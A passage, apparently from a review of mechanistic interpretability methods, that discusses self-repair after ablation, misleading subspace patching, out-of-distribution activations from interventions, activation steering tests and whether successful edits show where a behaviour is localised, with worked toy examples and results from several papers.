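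However, two of the heads listed as Backup Name Movers showed no measurable response to the swap. This may be because a swap is not equivalent to a knockout. A neuron's activation is a single number, so any replacement can only raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. A head's output is a vector, and its zero or mean value need not lie on the line between its outputs on two paired prompts. The Name Movers also still write a name after a swap, so a backup head that responds when they write no name might not react.

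Fixed slopes also do not easily explain Rushing and Nanda's findings on ordinary text. The neurons that compensated for a head changed from one prompt to the next, and some of the repair came from normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues did not test their account on ordinary text or measure how much normalisation contributes when a part is deleted. Their evidence supports the view that standing opposition is a common cause of self-repair, but does not yet show that it is the only one.

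### What to do when the logits barely move

A researcher who sees a small ΔB should first check that the intervention changed anything. If the replacement is almost the same as the original activation, the result is not evidence about whether the part matters. She can compare the site's activation and its direct contribution before and after the intervention. In a task with paired prompts, she can also calculate the dose on each prompt. She can inspect the shifts on individual prompts too, since some may be large even when the mean is small.

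Next, she can look for compensation by comparing the shift with the change in the part's own direct contribution. If that contribution fell by 3 and B fell by only 0.1, later parts or the normalisation made up the other 2.9. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale fixed at its original value shows how much of the 2.9 came from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda recommend fixing the scale this way and avoiding zero ablation, which can change the size of the residual stream the most. She can also patch a single path. If the part has no direct contribution, she can learn little about its importance by comparing the shift with that contribution, since the part's effects through two later routes may cancel.

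Testing several doses shows whether the result depends on the size of the intervention, but B can stay nearly flat even when the part matters. If the part contributes 3λ to B at dose λ and a later part that compensates for it contributes −2.8λ, the total changes by only 0.4 as the dose moves from +1 to −1. The researcher therefore also needs to record what later parts contribute at each dose. Doses outside the natural range may break the compensation and produce a large shift, but they also put the model in a state it would not normally reach.

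Joint ablation can reveal parts that substitute for each other, like the two inputs to an OR gate. Even when neither part is sufficient alone, removing one may trigger only some of the compensation that removing both would. When Ahmad and colleagues gave both core neurons in Gemma a dose of −3, 10 of 12 later units that normally oppose the right verdict switched to supporting it, compared with 3 when only one core neuron received that dose.

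Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. With Wang and colleagues' quicker approach, the researcher removes the part, sees which other parts' direct contributions rise, and then removes those as well. This could still miss a backup that works only through other parts. If the behaviour fails only when the likely backups are removed too, the original null result came from redundancy. If removing the part makes no difference even with those backups gone, the researcher has a much better reason to think it unimportant on those prompts, at least for the information that her replacement value removed.

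## Can an intervention move the logits without using the model's own mechanism?

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by moving the logits a great deal when applied at a site the model does not use for the behaviour. Part Q in the first made-up model was such a site. Activation patching can mislead in this way too, although it looks safer than steering because the values it inserts come from real runs. A patch that replaces only part of an activation can combine real values into an activation that no run produces.

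### Patching along a single direction

Researchers often suspect that a feature corresponds to a direction in a vector of activations, not to a whole head or MLP. To test a direction v of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If a is the activation on a source prompt and b is the activation on the base prompt, which they want to change, the patched activation is

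b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Components perpendicular to v keep their original values. Distributed alignment search finds v by gradient descent, adjusting the direction so that patching along it produces the intended output as reliably as possible.

The patch works only if v · a differs from v · b and moving the activation along v affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The first is a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the prompt but has no effect on later computation. The second is a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on every prompt. The model uses neither for the task, yet patching along their sum can change the answer.

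Suppose an MLP has two neurons, X and Y. X is 2 on the source prompt and −2 on the base prompt, but its output weight is zero. Y adds 3 times its activation to B, but its activation is 0 on both prompts. Other parts of the model make B equal to 3 on the source prompt and −3 on the base prompt. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v · a is 1.41 and v · b is −1.41, so patching along v adds 2 to each neuron's activation.

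| What the researcher patches | Activation (X, Y) after the patch | ΔB |
|---|---|---|
| X only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Y only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, 2) | +6 |

Patching along v raises B from −3 to 3, exactly its value on the source prompt, so the patch succeeds completely if judged by the output alone. But it creates the activation (0, 2), which neither prompt produces and which is perpendicular to both natural activations. Although X has no effect on the output, the difference in X between the prompts determines how far the patch moves Y.

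### A misleading direction in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the indirect object task. The layer 8 MLP lies on the path that carries a signal about where the repeated name first appeared from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the activations of the MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched in values from a prompt with the first two names swapped, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name.

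The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. This let the researchers split the MLP direction exactly into a disconnected part and a connected part. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later part of the model, so in the residual stream they counted a direction as disconnected if it has no effect on the queries of the three Name Movers.

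| Patch | Fractional logit-difference decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
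| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching all of the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction in their activations removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, although that part has no effect on its own. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test. It was similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

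Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, even more strongly than before. Random weights contain no learned mechanism for the task, so finding a direction like this in a layer is poor evidence that the layer contains such a mechanism.

They expect such directions in any MLP that sits between two parts of the model communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal as input, so its neuron activations differ between the prompts, including along directions that its output matrix ignores. The same matrix can write to the direction that carries the signal, even if it never does so on ordinary prompts.

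### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but reject the label. They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information over many neurons, and that a good method should find them.

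Part of their argument uses a toy network from the original paper. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 times the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the true route. If x is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changing the hidden units in those proportions doesn't change the output. When Wu and colleagues patched with only the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8. It rose by 0.8 instead of 4, a fifth of the original effect, so by this test the true route looks like an illusion too.

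However, the result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues scale it to length 1 and patch along that direction, which makes the output 5. With that scaling, their test rejects neither the third unit nor the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works, because it has only one output and the connected part of every direction therefore lies along the same line. Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds. Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later parts ignore, so a disconnected part is not in itself a sign of trouble.

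Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 Small. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. By comparison, patches in one of their own studies produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. They add that the fractional decrease can look large when the two names were nearly tied before the patch, because its denominator is then small. Near-ties are unlikely to explain the 46.7% decrease, though, because the average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't flip the answer.

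The reply is a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer. In the conference version of the original paper, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the indirect object result, because they tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

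The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The teams still disagree about how to describe a layer like this. In the two-neuron example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers B by 6, and patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises it by 6. One could say that the layer carries two strong signals that always cancel, or that it carries no signal, and the ordinary outputs would be the same under both descriptions.

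Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle this. They find cancellation less plausible because it would have to be nearly exact and would occur in almost every MLP between two communicating parts. The experiment with random weights supports their view, since the pair of signals appears there without training.

### When activations leave their natural range

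The problem extends beyond single directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching some coordinates of an activation will usually produce unnatural values if done often enough. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured three kinds of real intervention: patching along a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of distributed alignment search. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from one another.

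An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect. If later parts of the model respond only to the sign of some coordinate, raising it from 2 to 7 also has no effect. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that never reaches the output can still alter a middle layer and mislead a researcher studying that layer. Grant and colleagues call a change "pernicious" only if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, or alters behaviour the experiment does not test.

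One suggestion is to penalise distance from the natural activations while searching for a direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the distance without lowering the patches' accuracy, but distance may be the wrong thing to measure.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases in which they knew whether an intervention had used a foreign route. They planted extra pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A planted unit computes

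activation = max(0, u · x − t)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold t is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any prompt in the test set. The unit is therefore silent on every ordinary prompt, but an intervention can push x past the threshold. Liu and Chen then switched the planted pathways off. If a successful intervention stopped producing the intended answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

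They tried to detect these cases from the activation at the intervention site. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a wrong-mechanism success higher than a right-mechanism one, so 0.5 is guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The interventions that used the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

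Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. After an intervention, they rerun the model with every later MLP neuron at the last token held within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer. They then calculate how much of the decision disappears:

H = max(0, the fall in the answer's lead) / (the median lead on ordinary prompts)

If the new answer leads by 4 after the intervention and by 1 with the neurons held in range, and the median lead is 3, H is 1. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. It often failed when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Adding a step that moved combinations of neurons back towards natural ones helped in only some of those cases.

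The problem got worse when Liu and Chen optimised the intervention. They ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, and these pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of the successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. The results show that the search will use a suitable pathway if there is one, but they don't measure how often real models contain one.

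Among successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% depended on later neurons leaving their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5, the figure was about 30% in one demanding case, a subject–verb agreement task where the search had to avoid the directions that carry the real signal. The low rates do not contradict Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream and not on the neurons inside an MLP. A misleading MLP direction can also write an ordinary-looking signal to the stream, which would not push later neurons out of their usual range.

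### Editing a state that the model goes on to use

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes an edit that acts through the model's own computation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Each state has a region, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a phase, which has two values and also depends on the order of the moves. They trained separate models on two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

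They then edited the residual stream in layer 12 at the token for the current phase, moving it from its average for one phase towards its average for the other within a 16-dimensional subspace. The token itself stayed the same. If the model uses the edited value as the current phase, it should apply the next move to that phase rather than to the one written in the text.

The researchers scored only prompts on which the original and edited phases lead to different results. The model's prediction followed the edited phase on 80% of them under Q₈ and 91% under D₈, compared with about 2% after edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular subspaces.

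The edit might still have pushed the model towards an answer instead of changing the state. In a simpler version with two phases, 0 and 1, suppose the current phase is 0 and a move either keeps the phase or flips it:

| Next move | Prediction without an edit | After an edit that changes the state to 1 | After an edit that pushes the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |

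Both edits produce the same answer when the move is "keep", so only changing the move distinguishes them. In this *move-swap* test, the researchers held the edited state fixed and compared how often the prediction matched the move the model had received with how often it matched an alternative move. The gap was 57 percentage points under Q₈ and 68 under D₈. An edit that pushed a fixed answer would give a gap of about zero.

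The *conflicting-continuation* test checks for another possibility, that the inserted activation already contains its own next answer. The researchers copied in an activation from a real prompt with the other phase, where the next move had produced a different result from the one the current move should give. Under Q₈, the model followed the current move on 80% of prompts and the copied continuation on 20%. Under D₈, it did so on 90% and 10%.

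Results were similar in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%. In models trained only on final answers, the edit did no better than chance, so training on the written states had made the value usable. When the Qwen models wrote the states themselves, the final answer followed the edited state on 72% of prompts under Q₈ and 85% under D₈.

The researchers also blocked attention connections to trace the route of the edit's effect. Under Q₈, blocking one connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, and under D₈, blocking four removed about 69%. The paper reports that, with the Q₈ connection blocked, the model still predicted the right next phase on about 80% of unedited prompts. The model apparently has other ways to reach the answer, so the experiment shows that the edited value is enough to redirect the computation, but not that the model always relies on this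 route.

### Steering vectors at their natural size

The same researchers tested whether steering with function vectors works in a similar way. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts for a task. In the Q₈ model, steering produced the intended next phase on 64.3% of new examples, not far below the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the change it made, measured by squared length, lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. This does not rule out an indirect effect on the same state, because later layers might have converted the rest into a change of phase.

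The next experiments used two ordinary tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A correct prompt gave ten examples of the task followed by a new word, while a shuffled prompt paired the same examples with the wrong answers. Every intervention was applied at the last token of the shuffled prompt. The reference intervention copied in the residual stream from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the other effects as fractions of the reference gain.

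| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural change at a layer is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors moved the answer, but inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt at the same place produced less than 2% of the reference gain, so successful steering did not work by restoring that activation.

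If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking Qwen's vector by a factor of 77 would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the result. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which is within the reported margin of error. These results are therefore not evidence that the large vectors opened a hidden pathway. The one-layer replacement failed because the vectors came from heads in later layers than the one where the researchers added them, so the correct prompt's activation at that layer could not yet contain those heads' outputs.

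To test whether the model quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the researchers subtracted the vector again at later layers. If the model had done so, the effect should have survived subtraction a few layers later. Instead, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. In a second test, they gave the possible answers arbitrary labels and swapped which label was correct. The unsteered models usually followed the new labelling, but the steering effect did not, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

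The comparison covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. It also tests only the last token, so a natural task state could exist at other positions or across several layers. The vector's direction mattered more in Llama, which responded mainly to the vector built for its task, than in Qwen, which responded about as strongly to several other vectors of the same length.

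### An answer, a computation or a state

The paper separates three conclusions by the test that each one needs:

| Conclusion | Test | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the answer directly | Make the edit at the final output | The edit changes the reported answer |
| The edit changes later computation | Make the edit before later layers and see whether behaviour changes | Later computation responds to the edit |
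| The edit changes a state the model uses | Write in a different value, vary the next operation and check the resulting state | The model applies the state's usual update rule to the edited value |

Adding 5 to the logit for "Mary" changes the model's answer but none of its internal computation. An edit in a middle layer can do much the same if it affects the logits only directly, without acting through later layers. The researcher has to measure the indirect effect to show that later computation responds to the edit. Even a large indirect effect doesn't show that later parts of the model treat the edited value as the variable the researcher has in mind.

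The test for a state requires predicting how the same edit's effect should differ between contexts. This is hard for behaviours such as refusal, which have no known update rule, but possible for the indirect object task. An edit that changes the recorded position of the repeated name should favour Mary on some prompts and John on others, depending on where each name appears. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction had this effect on names they had not used to find it.

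Their MLP direction complicates this test because it fed the same position signal. Patching it moved the MLP's output strongly along the direction that shifts the Name Movers' attention, but the output barely moves that way on ordinary prompts. Later heads can therefore use an edited value in their normal way even when it comes from a site that does not normally supply it. Passing the test for a state is good evidence that the model uses such a state, but showing that the edited site helps to produce it still requires evidence from the unmodified model.

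## Does a successful edit show where the behaviour is controlled?

A successful edit is little evidence of where the unmodified model controls a behaviour unless edits at the proposed site work better than edits elsewhere. Researchers often find a site that seems responsible for a behaviour, change the model there, and take the expected change in behaviour as confirmation that they found the right place.

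### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for facts. They started with causal tracing, the form of denoising that Zhang and Nanda varied in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject, restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token position, and measures the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the right answer's lost probability that returns.

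On the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 on the clean run and 0.001 on the noised run. If restoring some group of layers raised that probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), the tracing effect would be 0.43.

Traced effects were largest, on average, in the early to middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. The developers of ROME, the editing method mentioned earlier, used this result to decide where to edit. ROME treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. The key k is the vector of neuron activations for the subject, and the value v is an output that makes the model state the new fact. The simplest edit that links them is

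W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Now W′k = v, and any input perpendicular to k gives the same output as before. ROME refines this formula with statistics on many other subjects.

If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, then editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and measured success with the rewrite score:

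(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer, so a score of 1 means the edit raised p as far as possible.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to explain the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of it, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

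ROME's high success rate makes these numbers less striking. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few differences between facts for tracing to predict. The poor result at the last layer probably explains much of the 94.7%. Experiments with other editing methods and aims provide better evidence, and in those, layer choice accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average.

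In these experiments, Hase and colleagues made the editing problem progressively more like causal tracing. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Unchanged | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Unchanged | Make the answer from the noised run more likely |
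| Fact erasure | Unchanged | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Unchanged | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each problem with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of either one or five layers. Once they accounted for the choice of layer, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3%, compared with 1.5% in the other problems. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact.

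The tracing could be at fault. It adds random noise and measures changes in probability, and Zhang and Nanda found that both choices can change where a model seems to process a fact. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero. The results also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts. All the facts were short English statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

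Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. ROME writes a new value into the residual stream, and that value can be strong enough to determine the answer regardless of what the layer contributed before. On this view, causal tracing measures where the unmodified model carries the fact, while editing measures where a new value can determine the answer. The first result need not predict the second, and a mismatch refutes neither. Hase and colleagues also note a difficulty with this explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream, yet edits succeed at almost any depth.

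### Truthfulness in Alpaca-7B

In the fact experiments, the editing method worked nearly everywhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from a case in which the proposed site did clearly better than random ones. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They first repeated an established recipe called inference-time intervention:

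1. For each head, train a probe to tell from its output whether an answer is truthful.
2. Select the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each selected head, subtract its average output on untruthful answers from its average on truthful ones.
4. Add a scaled version of this difference to the head's output while the model writes.

Fine-tuned GPT models judged the written answers. The main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so true but empty answers could not score well. Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, using the same steering method at a range of strengths. Steering the selected heads gave significantly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

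The recipe uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the edits, so this is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it looks. A head whose output barely distinguishes true answers from false ones gets both a low probe score and a noisy steering vector. Suppose the best possible edit at either of two sites would raise the score by 10, but the recipe's edits raise it by 8 at one site and 1 at the other. The gap of 7 comes from how well the recipe suits each site, since both sites offer equal control.

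Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. For each question, let B be the log-probability of a truthful answer minus that of an untruthful one. Their training objective penalises

(ΔB − 1/(2τ))²

so it pulls the shift towards a chosen target. They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to target shifts from 5 down to 1. At each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) W b

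to the residual stream. Here o joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer into one vector, and W is the matrix that carries those outputs to the stream. The trained vector b determines what the edit adds, and Wang and Veitch forced it to be zero outside the selected heads. A second trained vector, a, determines how strongly the edit acts on each input.

As an upper benchmark, they trained such edits with no restriction on the heads, which they treated as fine-tuning the whole model. Optimised edits at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as this benchmark and far better than the original recipe. However, optimised edits at 16 random heads often did just as well, even though these same heads had performed so badly under the original recipe.

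An edit to sixteen heads might succeed because it gives the search too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch sampled 24 heads at random and optimised an edit at each one separately. Five matched the full benchmark, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work this well, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The other 19 did not match it, so heads are not all interchangeable.

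The single-head edits were also less confined than their name suggests, because only b is restricted to one head. As the formula is written, a · o can depend on every head in the layer, so information from the other 31 heads could affect when the edit takes effect.

One objection is that training can install a new behaviour instead of revealing an existing one. The search favours any edit that makes truthful answers more likely, even if it acts through a route the model does not ordinarily use, as in Makelov and colleagues' MLP example. Success at random heads may show only that training can add truthful behaviour at many places in the model.

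That objection counts against claims that truthfulness is absent from the probe-selected heads, but it also undermines the original inference. If training can install the behaviour at random heads, it could have installed it at the selected heads too, and we can't tell from the output alone whether it did. Comparing optimised edits is fairer because each edit suits its site. A site's advantage under one fixed recipe is weaker evidence because it may disappear when the other sites get better edits.

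Wang and Veitch go further and say they see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised at heads that do no better than random ones. But the unmodified model might still route its judgement of truth through the selected heads, even though an edit elsewhere can have the same effect on its answers. To test this, a researcher would need to ablate or patch those heads in the unmodified model and do the same to other heads for comparison. When the experiment scored fixed multiple-choice answers instead of free text, the selected heads kept a slight advantage even with optimised edits, which is a small hint that they differ from other heads. Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence, and the experiment covers only one behaviour in one model.

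### Sign errors in five models

The inference can also fail in the other direction, when researchers find where a model produces a behaviour but can't easily change it there. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mistakes in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues the calculation correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and wrote a minus before a term that needed a plus. The term contributed +120 instead of −120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

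Agarwal and colleagues collected such errors, and correct solutions for comparison, from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They gave each model its own solution up to the token before the sign. The behaviour score was the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the opposite sign. To see at which layers this difference develops, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer as if it were the last.

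Among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and task. It also peaked late for most correct signs, except in Gemma on determinants, and for most signs in simple subtraction problems in four of the five models. "Localised" therefore means only that the written sign becomes most visible somewhere in a broad range of late layers. The logit lens would miss an earlier decision that the model had not yet expressed in terms of the two sign tokens.

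Next, they used direct logit attribution to find which late MLP layers push towards the sign, and they distinguished two kinds. A *stamp* pushes towards the same sign whatever the model writes. An *amplifier* pushes towards whichever sign the model is about to write. A layer's contribution on solutions where the model wrote a plus distinguishes the two:

| Kind of layer | Push on the written sign when it is minus | Push on the written sign when it is plus |
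|---|---|---|
| Stamp for minus | + | − |
| Amplifier | + | + |

On determinant errors where the model wrote a plus, layer 79 of Llama contributed 2.99 logits towards the plus on average, which makes it an amplifier. Layer 75 of Qwen contributed 0.72 logits against the plus, as a minus stamp would, and it also pushed against correct plus signs. Another layer in Qwen often kept those answers correct by pushing back towards plus. Some layers changed roles. Layer 58 of Gemma was a stamp on determinant errors but an amplifier on correct determinants and on integration by parts. Every fixed stamp that the researchers identified favoured minus.

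To steer the sign, they changed the output m of two late MLP layers:

m′ = m − α(m · d)d

The direction d is calculated by subtracting the unembedding row for plus from the row for minus, adjusting for the final normalisation, and scaling to length 1. At α = 1 the edit removes the layer's contribution along d, and at α = 3 it reverses that contribution and doubles its size. The table gives results at α = 3 on held-out errors where the model had written a minus. The late-peak figures also include the errors used to develop the method.

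| Model | Determinant errors peaking late | Mean ΔB, determinants | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
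| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks and the lowest flip rates. It also had the largest average shift on determinants, so judging control by ΔB alone would have ranked it first. The shift rarely changed the sign because the minus started with such a large lead. In the data used to develop the method, Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 for most of the other models and less for Mistral. The strongest standard edit left about 58% of the lead, which would reduce 17.8 logits to 10.3.

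In Phi-4, the push towards the written sign also comes from more layers. About 15 late MLP layers contributed to it, and the two steered layers supplied only 19% of the total MLP push on determinants. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 15 with their means, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits on average. They interpret this as redundancy, related to self-repair. The small drop is weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears, because a mean can preserve a push that a layer makes on nearly every prompt, and 88% of Phi-4's sign errors were minuses.

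Much stronger edits could flip some of Phi-4's signs. At α = 12, an edit to one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and an edit to another flipped 29 of 40 errors in integration by parts. Doses calculated separately for each case, based on its own response to steering, flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 errors in integration by parts. The 4% in the table therefore describes Phi-4's response to a standard dose and does not rule out other edits at these layers.

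Agarwal and colleagues argue that steering works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results do not fit this well. Llama's layer 79 is the clearest amplifier, yet Llama had the highest flip rate of any model on integration by parts, while Qwen, the clearest case of a stamp, had the second-lowest rates on both tasks. The steering formula also gives no reason to expect amplifiers to be harder to steer. When the model writes a minus, both kinds of layer push towards minus, and the edit removes or reverses that push. The size of the lead and the share of it that the edited layers supply explain Phi-4's result better.

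The edit also changed something other than the tendency to make mistakes, since on determinants it turned 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs into plus signs. In a separate experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced a late layer's output on an error with its average over correct solutions. This fixed almost no errors once they matched the solutions for the sign written. The late layers write the sign, but there is little evidence that they determine whether it is correct.

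Before testing each model on held-out data, the researchers recorded six predictions about it, most with a numerical pass mark. They dropped one pass mark before measuring anything, which left 29 checks, and 23 passed. Four of the six failures were near-misses for Gemma, at layers that turned out not to be its strongest. According to one appendix, the researchers identified Gemma's stronger layers from the held-out data, so its flip rates in the table are less independent than the others. A pass could also mean that steering had failed as predicted. For Phi-4, which had resisted steering on the earlier data, the researchers predicted that no more than 10% of signs would flip. The 23 passes show that the pattern held on new problems, but not that the stamp and amplifier explanation is correct.

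### When the aim is to remove knowledge

All three experiments judged edits mainly by the output they were designed to change. Where an edit is made may matter more when researchers want the change to last. Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as someone's private details, while keeping its other abilities. A model that stops giving the answer to one prompt may still give it when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further.

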